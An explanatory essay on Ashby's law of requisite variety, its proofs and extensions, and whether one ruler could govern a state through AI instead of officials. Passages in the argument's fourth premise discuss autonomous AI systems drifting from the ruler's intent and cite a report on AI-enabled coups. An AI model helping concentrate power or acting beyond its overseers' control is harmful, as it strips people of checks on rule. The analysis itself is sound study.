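# Ashby's Law of Requisite Variety and Whether One Ruler Can Govern a State Through AI

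## The claim that one ruler cannot regulate a state alone

Rulers have always governed through other people. A king needed collectors to gather taxes and someone to tell him how the harvest had gone before he set the rate. Officers commanded his troops, and police or their equivalents found out who was breaking the law. AI systems now do some of this work of gathering information and carrying out orders, and they may come to do much more of it. Could one person with final authority over a state (the "ruler" from here on) govern through AI systems instead of officials, officers and police?

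One reason to think that a ruler cannot regulate a state alone is the law of requisite variety, a general theorem about control that the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published in 1956. The law limits how far any controller can narrow the range of outcomes, based on how many different responses it can make and how many different disturbances it faces. It applies to thermostats and animals. If it also applies to governments, one person acting alone can keep very little of a country steady, and the rest of the regulation has to come from somewhere else.

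### Cybernetics, Ashby and Beer

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) followed the mathematician Norbert Wiener in defining the field as "the science of control and communication, in the animal and the machine". Cybernetics studies what a system does, regardless of what it is made of, so an engineer working on an automatic pilot and a physiologist working on the cerebellum could use the same concepts. Its typical question is why a system does only some of the things it could do. Ashby had societies in view from the start, and listed the ant-hill and the human economy among the systems that the older method of varying one factor at a time could not handle.

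Ashby (1903–1972) came to cybernetics from medicine. He studied at St Bartholomew's Hospital in London, and by 1936 he was a pathologist at a mental hospital, filling a private journal with ideas about how the nervous system is organised. The journal grew to more than 7,000 pages, according to the British Library's *Pioneering cybernetics* (2016). In March 1948 he got a machine working that was meant to reproduce the way a brain adapts, and newspapers called it a robot brain. He named it the Homeostat, after homeostasis, the process by which the body keeps its temperature and other conditions within limits. This background explains much of his theory, which takes an organism staying alive as its model case of control.

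Stafford Beer (1926–2002) applied the law to management and then to government. He was a British specialist in operational research, the use of mathematics to help organisations make decisions, and had headed a cybernetics department at United Steel. His theory of government relies on amplifiers, which increase a controller's variety, and attenuators, which reduce the variety the controller must face. From 1971 he worked for Salvador Allende's government in Chile on Cybersyn, a network of about 500 telex machines that would carry production reports from state-run enterprises to Santiago. The coup of 1973 ended the project before it was complete. Beer and his colleagues wanted workers and plant managers to keep their autonomy, and did not design the system for a lone ruler.

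### Variety, disturbance and the fencer

Ashby used a tortoise and a fencer to mark the two ends of a range of ways to avoid injury. The tortoise's shell reduces all sorts of blows and bites to the same negligible pressure, so the tortoise need not know which is coming. The fencer, who wears no armour, has to watch the opponent, work out what is coming and respond with the right move.

Suppose a fencer's opponent has eight lines of attack. Each attack is a *disturbance*, an event that would push the outcome away from the goal if nobody responded. The fencer is the *regulator* (or "controller"), which is whatever chooses the responses. The outcomes acceptable to the regulator form the *target set*, which for the fencer contains only "unhurt".

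*Variety* is the number of distinguishable states in a set, so the attacks have a variety of eight. Ashby also used the word for the base-2 logarithm of that number, which he measured in *bits*. Eight is 2 × 2 × 2, so eight attacks make 3 bits, and three well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the attack. Bits are convenient because they turn multiplication into addition. In one of Ashby's exercises, a farmer can distinguish only the eight breeds of chick, which is 3 bits, and his wife can distinguish only the two sexes, which is 1 bit. Together they can sort chicks into sixteen classes, which is 4 bits.

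In the duel, suppose each parry stops exactly one of the eight attacks (3 bits), and each attack that gets through wounds a different part of the body. A fencer with eight parries, and eyes quick enough to choose among them, can always stay in the target set. With only four parries (2 bits), four of the attacks get through. Ashby's law says that, under stated conditions, the variety of outcomes cannot fall below the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the regulator. Here that is 3 minus 2, or 1 bit, so there must be at least two different outcomes, and "unhurt" cannot be the only one. The law sets only a minimum, and this fencer does worse, with five possible outcomes: four different wounds and "unhurt".

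Quick eyes matter as much to a fencer as the number of parries he knows, because a fencer who knows all eight but cannot see which attack is coming cannot pick the right one. Ashby therefore stated the law in a second form, that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. *Channel capacity* is the most information that a person or device can take in and act on in a given time.

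The variety of a system depends partly on who is observing it. A semaphore with two arms, each with eight positions, can make 64 signals, but a distant observer who cannot tell one arm from the other can distinguish only 36. Similarly, a tax office that records only whether a household has paid sees two possible states of that household, where a neighbour might see dozens.

Counting combinations can also overstate the variety. Three lamps can make eight patterns, but a British traffic light uses only four. Ashby called any such shortfall a *constraint*. A state's problems are also constrained, since a drought that hits one district usually hits its neighbours.

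Ashby's own statement of the law requires a regulator to match the variety of disturbances. Most of what people do on an ordinary day does not threaten anything the ruler is trying to hold steady, so the ruler can leave it alone. The popular wording, found in Principia Cybernetica Web's online reference entry *Law of Requisite Variety*, requires the regulator to have at least as much variety as the system it regulates. On that reading, a ruler would have to match everything that millions of people might do, which no one could do alone.

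*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes *intrinsic* variety, what a system can do, from *effective* variety, what it will do, and applies Ashby's law to effective variety. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks intrinsic variety. An army that could put down a revolt but refuses to fire has plenty of intrinsic variety but lacks the effective variety the ruler needs.

### The argument in five steps

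Ashby made an early version of the sceptical argument in a few lines of his book. He admitted that the law is hardly worth stating in small cases, such as that of a press photographer who has twenty subjects that differ in distance and exposure and so needs a camera with at least twenty settings. For a case where intuition fails, he chose a dictator. He wrote that Hitler's control over Germany, though commonly described as total, amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more" as far as regulation went. He added that this had yet to be tested, and that the statement's chief virtue for the time being was its exactness.

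Ashby's remark leaves out AI, and it leaves out how dictators get other people to work for them. With those parts added, the argument runs like this:

1. Keeping a state's outcomes within bounds needs responses that vary with its disturbances.
2. Those disturbances exceed what one person can take in and answer.
3. The missing variety must come from other regulators.
4. AI cannot supply it while staying at the ruler's command, because AI either only condenses what reaches the ruler or else brings control problems of its own.
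5. So the ruler still depends on people.

Premise 1 claims that a state, like the fencer, must mostly choose its responses to threats as they arise, rather than rely on a fixed defence like the tortoise's shell. Some fixed defences do work for a state. A sea wall protects against every storm up to a certain height without anyone having to choose a response. But a bank run and a mutiny call for different responses, and the one that settles the first may make the second worse. How demanding the premise is depends on the target set. A ruler who wants only to remain in office can accept a wide range of outcomes, while one who also wants to keep the price of bread, the birth rate and the content of private conversation within narrow bands has a far harder job. A sceptic should say which ruler the argument is about.

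Another of Ashby's exercises illustrates premise 2 with numbers. A general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day, making ten million in all. He receives intelligence from ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at 2 bits a letter. Together they deliver 576,000 bits a day, under 6 per cent of what complete regulation would require. Even if he already knew everything, he could dictate orders at only 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, or 360,000 bits a day, which is less than the signallers deliver. Ashby invented these numbers for the exercise, and real divisions move under constraints that would reduce the ten million. But a ruler has to regulate more than an army, including the courts and the water supply.

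If the ruler's capacity falls short and the bounds stay where they are, something else must do the rest of the regulating, which is premise 3. Ashby described an arrangement in which a controller decides the target outcome and a separate regulator, which must obey the controller, deals with the disturbances. If the regulator is perfect, the controller gets whatever outcome it chooses, regardless of the disturbances. A ruler who orders a ministry to hold the price of bread is in roughly that position. The ruler gives a one-sentence order, and the officials deal with failed harvests, hoarding and mill fires. A dictator with one man-power can therefore preside over a state that does a great deal, because other people supply the rest of the man-power.

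Officials can steal, stall or conspire, and soldiers can stay in their barracks. A ruler who depends on them therefore has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate, which makes this dependence a political matter as well as a staffing one.

Premise 4 is that AI does not solve this problem, and it has two parts. The first concerns AI that summarizes information for the ruler, such as a system that reduces ten thousand reports to a single page overnight. The ruler now has time to read the summary, but can still make only as many distinctions as one page allows and can give no more orders than before. The system reduces the number of disturbances the ruler reads about without reducing the number that occur in the country.

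The other half concerns AI systems that act on their own, for example by settling claims, moving supplies or directing patrols. These systems add responses, but their behavior can also vary, sometimes in ways the ruler did not intend, and something has to keep it within bounds. If the ruler has to do this, the shortage in premise 2 returns, with machines to supervise instead of officials. If engineers and auditors do it, the ruler depends on them. If nobody does it, the systems may govern the country competently but not as the ruler wishes. This is why the words "while staying at the ruler's command" are needed.

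The argument draws on several fields. Cybernetics supplies premises 1 and 3 and the arithmetic behind premise 2. Complexity science, which studies systems of many interacting parts whose behavior is hard to predict from the parts alone, gives reasons to think that a society's variety is very large. The point that rulers need the cooperation of people who can withhold it comes from work on autocracy, which does not usually measure things in bits. Premise 4 is the least settled, because Ashby and Beer were writing decades before any machine could read a ministry's correspondence and draft the reply.

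Premise 4 is also the main point of dispute. Someone can accept the first three premises and still expect a ruler to manage without people, because nothing in Ashby's picture of an obedient regulator requires it to be human, so the other regulators could be machines. A 2025 report on AI-enabled coups makes a similar argument, that AI could replace the people whose cooperation a seizure of power has needed. Refuting premise 4 would require showing that AI systems can do more than summarise, that they add more regulation than it takes to keep them in line, and that supervising them does not make the ruler dependent on a new set of people.

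## What the law of requisite variety proves

Premises 2 and 3 both depend on Ashby's law, so it matters exactly what he proved and under which conditions. The proof is short and uses only a table and some counting.

### The table game

Ashby imagined a game between two players, D (the disturber) and R (the regulator), who can both see the table below. D picks a row, then R sees D's choice and picks a column. The letter where the row and column meet is the outcome, and R wins if it is an *a*.

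| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | b | a | c |
| **2** | a | c | b |
| **3** | c | b | a |

R can win every time here by answering row 1 with β, row 2 with α and row 3 with γ. R could also force *b* every time, or *c*, so R has complete control over the outcome. Most tables don't give R this much control. If some row contains no *a*, R loses whenever D picks that row.

In a real case of regulation, the rows are the disturbances and the columns are the responses. The table shows what happens when a given response meets a given disturbance, which the regulator has to take as given. A single disturbance can be complicated. In one of Ashby's examples, a railway signalman's disturbance is a whole pattern of trains arriving at once.

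Nobody can prove much about such tables in general, because they can contain anything. Ashby therefore looked at tables in which no outcome appears twice in the same column. In other words, if R gives the same response to two different disturbances, the results differ. Call this the no-repetition condition. The table below, modelled on one of Ashby's, has nine rows and three columns:

| | α | β | γ |
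|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | e | g | k |
| **2** | k | f | e |
| **3** | g | k | f |
| **4** | b | b | b |
| **5** | c | c | q |
| **6** | h | m | h |
| **7** | d | j | d |
| **8** | j | a | p |
| **9** | n | h | l |

Each outcome appears at most once in each of the three columns, so R can get the same outcome from at most three of the nine rows. The nine rows must therefore produce at least three different outcomes. In general, a table with r rows and c columns leaves at least r/c different outcomes, whatever R does.

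R can get *k* from rows 1, 2 and 3 by playing γ, α and β. Row 4 contains only *b*, so R must accept a second outcome there. No two of rows 1, 4, 5, 7 and 9 share a letter, so each needs its own outcome. R therefore cannot keep the number of outcomes down to three on this table, and the best it can do is five (*k*, *b*, *c*, *j* and *h*).

### The law in bits

Taking base-2 logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

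V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

Here V(O), V(D) and V(R) are the varieties of the outcomes, the disturbances and the responses, all in bits. Suppose there are 1,024 kinds of disturbance (10 bits). To hold the outcomes to four (2 bits), a regulator needs at least 256 responses (8 bits). To hold them to one (0 bits), it needs at least 1,024 responses (10 bits). Halving the number of possible outcomes requires doubling the minimum number of responses.

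The law also implies that when a regulator succeeds, the disturbances it faced did not exceed its capacity. In one of Ashby's exercises, the bridge of a ship can order one of nine speeds at most once every five seconds, and the wheel can take one of fifty rudder positions each second, for a total of about 6.3 bits a second. Ships do steer safely with this equipment, so the gusts, shoals and traffic that threaten them cannot normally amount to more than that. The same reasoning could apply to governments. If a small ministry has kept something steady for decades, the disturbances that needed different responses were probably few, however complicated the matter looked from outside.

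Counting kinds of disturbance has a drawback, which is that a flood that comes once a century counts for as much as a late train. Ashby therefore proved the law again using *entropy*, which is the average number of bits it takes to say which of several possible events has happened, given how likely each one is. If all the events are equally likely, entropy and variety in bits are the same number. Write H(D), H(R) and H(E) for the entropies of the disturbances, the responses and the outcomes, and read the bar in H(R|D) as "once you know". So H(R|D) is the uncertainty that remains about the response once you know the disturbance. The proof has four steps:

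1. You can add up the uncertainty about the disturbance and the response in either order, so H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R).
2. The no-repetition condition means that, for a given response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance, so H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R).
3. Therefore H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R). The right-hand side is the joint entropy of responses and outcomes, which can never be more than H(R) + H(E).
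4. Rearranging gives H(E) ≥ H(D) − [H(R) − H(R|D)].

The quantity in square brackets is the *mutual information* between responses and disturbances, which measures how much you can learn about the disturbance from the response. It is largest when the disturbance completely determines the response. If a ruler picks one of eight responses by rolling an eight-sided die, his responses have 3 bits of variety but no mutual information with the disturbances, so they do nothing to narrow the outcomes.

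This version of the law closely resembles theorem 10 of Claude Shannon, who founded information theory. When a message picks up noise and a second channel carries corrections, the corrections can remove no more noise than that channel can carry information. Ashby recalled in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1958) that he had found his own law first and noticed the connection afterwards. His disturbance corresponds to Shannon's noise and his regulator to the correction channel. The message in Ashby's case is constant, because the regulator is trying to keep the outcome unchanged.

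### Sixty-four crises and eight responses

Suppose a ruler's provinces can suffer 64 kinds of crisis (6 bits), and the ruler has eight standard responses (3 bits), such as sending troops, sending grain, suspending a tax or replacing the governor. If no response gives the same result for two kinds of crisis, the 64 kinds lead to at least 64/8 = 8 different outcomes (3 bits). The ruler wants only one outcome, a calm province, but will get at least seven others, even with perfect information and judgment.

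A response need not work differently on every crisis. Sending grain may end a shortage equally well whether the cause was drought, flood, blight or a blocked road. If each of eight responses settles eight of the 64 kinds of crisis, and together they cover all 64, the ruler can restore calm every time.

Ashby covered this case too, in an extension of the law that popular accounts tend to leave out. If an outcome can appear up to k times in the same column, the minimum falls to

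V(O) ≥ V(D) − log k − V(R)

which for the provinces is 6 − 3 − 3 = 0 bits. Zero bits means a single outcome. The ruler also needs less information than before. It is enough to know which of the eight groups a crisis belongs to, which takes 3 bits instead of 6.

Ashby has an exercise where two responses are enough for three disturbances. A butler is expecting one of three guests but does not know which. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. The butler can serve whoever comes, because sherry suits both men and gin suits Mrs B.

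The butler's problem suggests a better way to count what a regulator needs. The regulator needs the smallest set of responses that includes at least one acceptable response to each disturbance. That set has two members for the butler and eight for the ruler, and for the fencer it is all eight parries. For storms below a certain height, the set has one member, a sea wall.

The popular version of the law is therefore wrong as stated. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, another page of Principia Cybernetica, states that a controller can control something only to the extent that it has enough internal variety to represent it. Under that rule, the butler would need to tell all three guests apart, and the ruler would need to tell all 64 crises apart.

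*A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2022) makes the popular wording of the law true by counting two states of the environment as one unless they require different behavior from the regulator. Under that definition, the regulator needs at least as many states as its environment. But the law doesn't determine which states to merge, and the answer depends on what the ruler wants. If the goal is to prevent starvation this winter, a drought and a blockade require the same response and can be merged. They may need to be counted separately if the goal is for the province to feed itself next year, because the drought may require wells and the blockade a navy.

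Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam also point out that a government needs variety in the right places as well as enough in total. In their example, if towns have different educational needs and the capital sets a single education policy for all of them, the government fails even if the capital has a thousand policies to choose from. Trade policy has the opposite problem, since it makes little sense for each city to deal separately with a corporation that operates in all of them. Parts that act in concert give up some of their freedom to act separately, so a government that is very good at coordinated action has less capacity to handle local differences.

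Some disturbances need no response. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) compares small disturbances to raindrops hitting a surface, which a large structure can withstand without responding to each drop. It criticises Ashby's law for not distinguishing these from large disturbances. The criticism is fair to the formula that most people quote, but a little unfair to Ashby, whose extension of the law allows for a world that blocks some variety by itself.

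### Why waiting for errors is never enough

A thermostat responds to cold weather only after the room has started to cool. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) calls this error-controlled regulation and contrasts it with cause-controlled regulation, in which the regulator gets its information directly from the disturbance.

An error-controlled regulator can never be perfect. If it held the temperature exactly constant, the temperature would carry no information about the weather, and the regulator would have nothing to act on. Some error must occur before the regulator can respond, so the entropy of the outcomes can never reach zero. A cause-controlled regulator has no such limit in principle.

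In Conant and Ashby's example, a centre in a cow's brain generates more heat when the blood gets colder, which is error control. But if you blow ice-cold air past the cow, the temperature in its brain rises without falling first. Nerves in the skin detect the cold air and the body responds before the blood can cool, so the centre in the brain is only a reserve.

A ruler who learns about grain shortages from bread riots is relying on error control. To act earlier, he would have to watch the rainfall, the mills and the shipping, and there are usually many more causes to watch than outcomes. Better regulation therefore requires more information from his sources. But perfect regulation may not be worth the effort. If the ruler's target set allows some fluctuation in the price of bread, error control may keep the price within it most of the time, provided he responds quickly enough and the first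 errors do little damage. Error control is much worse for something like a coup, because the first error may remove him from power before he can correct it.

### Whether a regulator needs a model

Anyone who acts on causes needs some idea of their effects. An *internal model* is a regulator's representation of the system it regulates (an "AI model" is a trained AI system). Conant and Ashby claimed to prove that every good regulator must be a model of its system. If they were right, a ruler or a ruler's machinery would have to contain something like a working copy of the country.

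Conant and Ashby's proof measures success by the entropy of the outcomes, with lower entropy meaning better regulation. A regulator might respond to the same state of the system in ways that sometimes lead to outcome A and sometimes to outcome B. It could lower the entropy by always producing whichever of the two is already more common overall, since that would make the outcomes less evenly spread. So in any given state, the best regulator uses only responses that lead to the same outcome. It needs only one of these responses, so it can follow a rule that assigns a single response to each state. They called a regulator that follows such a rule a model.

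Conant and Ashby admitted that other regulators could do just as well without following such a rule, but dismissed them as "unnecessarily complex". The theorem therefore covers only the simplest of the best regulators. They still concluded that making a model was compulsory, no longer optional, and that the brain must form models of its environment in order to learn.

John Wentworth, a researcher who writes about the theory of agents, attacked this conclusion in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). He wrote that the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's paper might be the most misleading he had seen in mathematics. His main complaint is about the word "model". Conant and Ashby's definition covers any rule that assigns one response to each state, so a regulator that copies its input counts as a model, and so does one that gives the same response in every state. The proof also assumes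 that the regulator has perfect information about the system's state, so it has nothing to infer.

Other readers have also criticized the good regulator paper. *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* calls its main theorem correct but trivial. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* is more favorable but still finds misleading claims in the paper. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) credits the theorem with inspiring later work but considers its premises very unlikely to hold in real settings.

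Wentworth repaired the theorem in stages. He first considered a regulator that has only some evidence about the system. The best simple regulator then behaves *as if* it had worked out how likely each state was, given the evidence, and chosen its response on that basis. This doesn't prove that the regulator actually has a model of the system. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) extends this kind of result to systems in which chance also affects the outcome.

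Wentworth needed four conditions to show that the regulator contains a real model. The regulator must make the best possible decisions. Its information must arrive in at least two instalments, so that it has to store the first until the second arrives. Storing information must carry a penalty, so that the regulator keeps as little as it can. Depending on the later information, the regulator must face many different problems, enough that any difference in what the first instalment implied about the system would change the best answer to at least one of them.

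Suppose a ministry receives reports on the whole country in January and cannot keep them all. In June it will have to make a decision, but nobody knows yet whether it will be about a war, a harvest or an epidemic. The ministry needs to keep whatever might bear on any of these, and nothing else. Wentworth proved that under his conditions the regulator, here the ministry, must store exactly how probable each state of the system is, given the first batch of information. That stored information can fairly be called a model. But the result applies only to a regulator that makes perfect decisions and stores nothing unnecessary, a standard no real ministry meets.

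*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that applies to every good regulator but uses a looser idea of what a model is. The proof starts from the combined states of a regulator and its environment, some of which are acceptable. The regulator is good if there is a set of acceptable combinations that the pair never leaves once it is inside. For each state of the regulator, an observer can list the environment states that might accompany it and treat the list as the regulator's "belief". The paper proves that these lists change over time in a way that fits the evidence, much as a reasonable person's beliefs would if that person were also allowed to forget things. So an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having a model.

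However, the model may be trivial. The paper's example is a doorstop, which works by staying in place. It has only one state, so its one "belief" never changes. A detective is at the other extreme, ruling out suspects as clues come in, with beliefs that depend heavily on what has happened. Governments use both kinds of regulator, since a sea wall works like the doorstop and an office that hunts for tax fraud has to be more like the detective.

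The 1970 paper's proof that the best regulator would have a model does not make a good enough model any easier to build. *Requisite Complexity*, Crutchfield's commentary on the paper, draws on what mathematicians have since learned about chaos and self-organization, which make complex systems inherently hard to predict.

Under all of these theorems, the model can be in the obedient regulator that deals with the disturbances instead of in the ruler's head. The ruler then needs to know only what outcome to ask for.

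### What a bit of information is worth

In 1999 the physicists Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a more general limit, which does not need the no-repetition condition. They compared open-loop controllers, which act without looking at the system, with closed-loop controllers, which look first. The limit is

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

where ΔH is the reduction in the system's entropy, ΔH(open) is the largest reduction that any controller could achieve without looking, and I(X;C) is the mutual information between the system X and the controller C. Each bit of information about the system can therefore add at most one bit of control to what the controller could have achieved blind.

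Their simplest example amounts to a switch that is equally likely to be on or off. The controller can leave it alone or flip it. If the controller cannot see the switch, neither action makes its position any more certain. If it can see the switch, it has one bit of information and can make sure the switch always ends up off. That removes one bit of entropy, the most the limit allows.

If the controller is given a third action, which turns the switch off whatever its position, it no longer needs to check the position first. Governments have similar actions. A curfew is meant to empty the streets whether people were going to a riot or to the cinema, so the ruler does not need to know which, although he does need police who can tell whether anyone is outside. Touchette and Lloyd's open-loop term plays much the same role as log k in Ashby's extension, because both account for what a regulator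 can achieve without telling one disturbance from another.

*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025), a guide to the theorem, gives an example in which one bit of information helps very little. A computer picks a string of five binary digits, with every string equally likely, and you enter a string of your own. If yours matches, the computer prints 00000. Otherwise it prints the string it picked. Your goal is to make the output as predictable as possible. The entropy starts at 5 bits, and the best blind guess reduces it to 4.94. If you can see the first digit, you can reduce it to 4.85, and with two digits to about 4.6. With all five, you can match the string every time and reduce the entropy to zero. Seeing the first digit therefore reduces the entropy by less than a tenth of a bit more than guessing blind, far below the limit of one bit.

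Information is also useless if the controller ignores it or has no action that makes a difference. Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, calls a controller "optimal" only if it gets a full bit of improvement from every bit it gathers. A ruler with informers in every village but only one regiment falls far short of this, because he can act on little of what he learns.

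Some systems also become less predictable when left alone. Touchette and Lloyd analyzed a chaotic system, in which small differences keep growing. If the range of possible states doubles at every step, a controller whose actions cannot slow the doubling must take in at least one bit of information per step to keep the uncertainty from increasing. A rapidly spreading panic may behave this way, in which case a monthly report would be too infrequent to help, however accurate it was.

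Entropy is an odd measure of success for a ruler because it ignores how much each outcome matters. Whether the palace guard has joined the plotters is one bit of information, but knowing it could save the regime. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, a blog post by dr s (2023), uses a different measure, under which a single bit of observation can unlock arbitrarily many bits of optimization. Touchette and Lloyd's limit still holds for entropy, and Delvenne and Sandberg later extended their analysis to other measures of performance, according to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021). Anyone applying such a limit to politics should first check that its measure fits what the ruler cares about.

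### Dewhurst's objection

In *The Status of Requisite Variety*, Dewhurst (1991) argued that Ashby's idea is "not a generally applicable law but a limited tautology". Dewhurst added that people who treat it as a fact about the world overlook a wide class of phenomena that contradict it, and may miss good ways to design a controller.

Ashby would have accepted that the law is a tautology. He wrote that it owes nothing to experiment, and compared it to the fact that four objects can form a square while three cannot. No new machine will overturn it, which makes it useful for ruling plans out. Suppose a ruler has eight responses for 64 crises, and the same response gives a different result in each crisis. That ruler cannot bring every province to the same state, and someone who knows the law can reject the plan before anyone tries it. The notebook entry *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972* similarly describes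 the law as a very simple theorem with profound consequences.

But the plan fails only if the conditions hold, and that depends on facts about the provinces that a proof can't establish. Dewhurst is right that people often skip this step. Someone who believes that a controller must match the variety of its whole system will overlook responses that solve many problems at once, defences that work without anyone choosing a response, and targets loose enough to make most disturbances harmless. Each of these lets a ruler govern with less variety than is necessary under the popular version of the law, without contradicting the theorem Ashby proved. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam also stress that comparing variety can prove that a regulator is inadequate but never that it is adequate, since it might have all the right responses and still choose the wrong ones.

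Ashby's remark that Hitler's control amounted to one man-power is about how much Hitler could regulate by choosing different responses to different events. A nationwide blackout order uses hardly any of that capacity, because it is the same for every town on every night, yet it greatly reduces the variety in what the country does after dark. The one man-power becomes a serious limit only where the disturbances are too different for a single order to cover them.

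## One person's capacity and the variety of a state

Premise 2 of the sceptical argument is that a state's disturbances exceed what one person can take in and respond to. In his 1958 paper, Ashby applied his limit on channel capacity to individual people, and added that a well-organised team can exceed what any one member could manage. Testing the premise requires estimates of the ruler's channel capacity and the variety of the disturbances. Scientists have measured human channel capacity often enough to agree roughly on its size. The variety of the disturbances is much harder to estimate, and it depends heavily on what the ruler is trying to achieve.

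The channel runs from the disturbance to the response, and its narrowest part limits how much information gets through. One of Ashby's exercises is about an insect whose optic nerve has a hundred fibres, each carrying 20 bits a second. The insect faces ten dangers, each of which may be present or absent in a given second. The dangers produce 10 bits a second and the nerve can carry 2,000, so the nerve is wide enough, but another part of the insect may be too narrow. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, calculated from other researchers' recordings that a tethered fly's steering conveys only about 0.62 bits a second about a rotating scene. A single neuron in the fly's visual system conveys about a hundred times as much.

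People have the same problem on a larger scale. The light-sensitive cones in one human eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, and almost none of that affects what the person does.

### Ten bits a second

After reviewing nearly a century of measurements, Zheng and Meister concluded that a person's actions carry about 10 bits of information a second. They count how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring variations that don't affect the task, such as how hard a typist hits the keys. A very good typist types 120 words a minute, or ten keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

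Slow fingers might explain this, so they also looked at tasks that separate perception from movement. A Rubik's cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One record-holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded, taking in about 11.8 bits a second. A memory champion learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards (226 bits) in 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits a second. Another learned 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, which is about 5 bits a second.

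Ten bits a second is a round number, and the same review includes measurements well above it for reading (28 to 45), speech (39) and recognizing objects (30 to 50). The figure for speech depends on the method. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) used a language model to estimate how surprising each word in a conversation was, given the words before it, and got about 13 bits a second. Someone following a conversation can often guess what comes next, and so learns less from each word than someone who hears it out of context. *Vision* (2025) puts the bottleneck in seeing higher, at around 100 bits a second.

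The main criticism is that the figure leaves out most of what the brain does. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, told The New York Times in 2024 that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate". He and J. Andrew Pruszynski later developed the point in a published comment. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) summarizes the comment's argument that the limit appears to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. Sauerbrei had already called the case for conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Since a ruler reads reports and chooses policies by deliberate thought, the criticism does little to raise the estimate of the ruler's capacity.

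A ruler might learn about the country unconsciously over the years. Zheng and Meister considered this kind of learning, using experiments in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The stripes changed the wiring of the kittens' brains, but narrowing the range of angles a kitten sees from 180 degrees to about 40 amounts to only about 2 bits of information, even if the brain learns it perfectly. Zheng and Meister accept that people might take in much more unconsciously, but know of no convincing account of how.

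People also seem to think deliberately about only one thing at a time. Meister told Scientific American that the gap between what the senses take in and what people do would be smaller if we could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, each at 10 bits a second. A ministry with 1,000 officials can think in parallel this way, which is how Ashby's team exceeds the limit on each of its members.

The limit of 10 bits a second applies to choices, and a few choices can have very large effects. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of a skilled cube-solver who decides only a few times a second which face to turn, while trained fingers handle the grip and timing. A short sentence can also convey a great deal to someone who shares the speaker's background. A ruler can say "Same as last year" in about a second, and it can set a ministry to work for months. But the order can't include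 distinctions that the ruler hasn't made, so if one province now needs something different, somebody else has to notice.

### A day of governing

At 10 bits a second, a ruler who works for twelve hours without a break can handle 432,000 bits a day. In a country of 50 million people, each person might raise one yes-or-no question a day that the ruler must answer. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely and each answer is independent of the others, the answers come to 50 million bits a day, about 116 times what the ruler can handle.

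The population and the number of matters are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. The human rate is uncertain too, but changing it within the range of the estimates doesn't close the gap:

| Assumed rate (bits a second) | Where the rate comes from | Bits in 12 hours | 50 million bits is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | memorizing binary digits | 216,000 | 231 times |
| 10 | Zheng and Meister's overall figure | 432,000 | 116 times |
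| 39 | speech, counted without much context | 1,684,800 | 30 times |
| 50 | fastest object recognition | 2,160,000 | 23 times |
| 100 | *Vision*'s bottleneck | 4,320,000 | 12 times |

Ashby invented the numbers for his example of a general with ten signallers, but they are surprisingly close to these measurements. The general dictates orders at 500 bits a minute, or about 8 bits a second. His signallers together send 20 bits a second, twice as fast as he could take it in. If he kept reading for four hours after they stopped, he would still have 144,000 bits left to read, and he would have had no time to give any orders. The reports are more than he can read, even though they contain far too little information to describe the enemy.

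However, totals like these can mislead in both directions. They overstate the ruler's capacity because real decisions take much longer than their size in bits implies. If one person can handle 432,000 bits a day, then 116 people could deal with all 50 million matters, but each would have to settle ten a second, all day. No country of that size gets by with 116 officials. A verdict of guilty or not guilty is at most 1 bit, but a judge may need six hours of testimony to reach it. A ruler who heard cases like that for twelve hours would decide two of them, producing at most 2 bits.

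The totals can also exaggerate the disturbances. Suppose that on a given day only one person in 10,000 has a problem that needs the ruler, or about 5,000 people in the whole country. Identifying them takes about 74,000 bits on average instead of 50 million, because learning that a particular person has no problem gives very little information when almost nobody has one. The ruler could absorb that in about two hours. If one person in 1,000 has a problem, the figure rises to about 570,000 bits, slightly more than the ruler could absorb in a day.

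Even in the two-hour version, the ruler would learn who had a problem but not what it was, and would have about a second and a half for each person. Somebody would also have had to find those 5,000 people among the 50 million, and the ruler's 74,000 bits don't include that work.

### The same country with two different goals

The variety a ruler faces depends mostly on what the ruler wants. Suppose the same imaginary country is divided into 1,000 towns of 50,000 people, and one ruler wants only to avoid a revolt this year. If each town is either quiet or restless on a given day, describing the whole country takes at most 1,000 bits, which a person can absorb in under two minutes. If the ruler also has to choose one of eight responses for each town, each choice is 3 bits, and making them all takes another five minutes.

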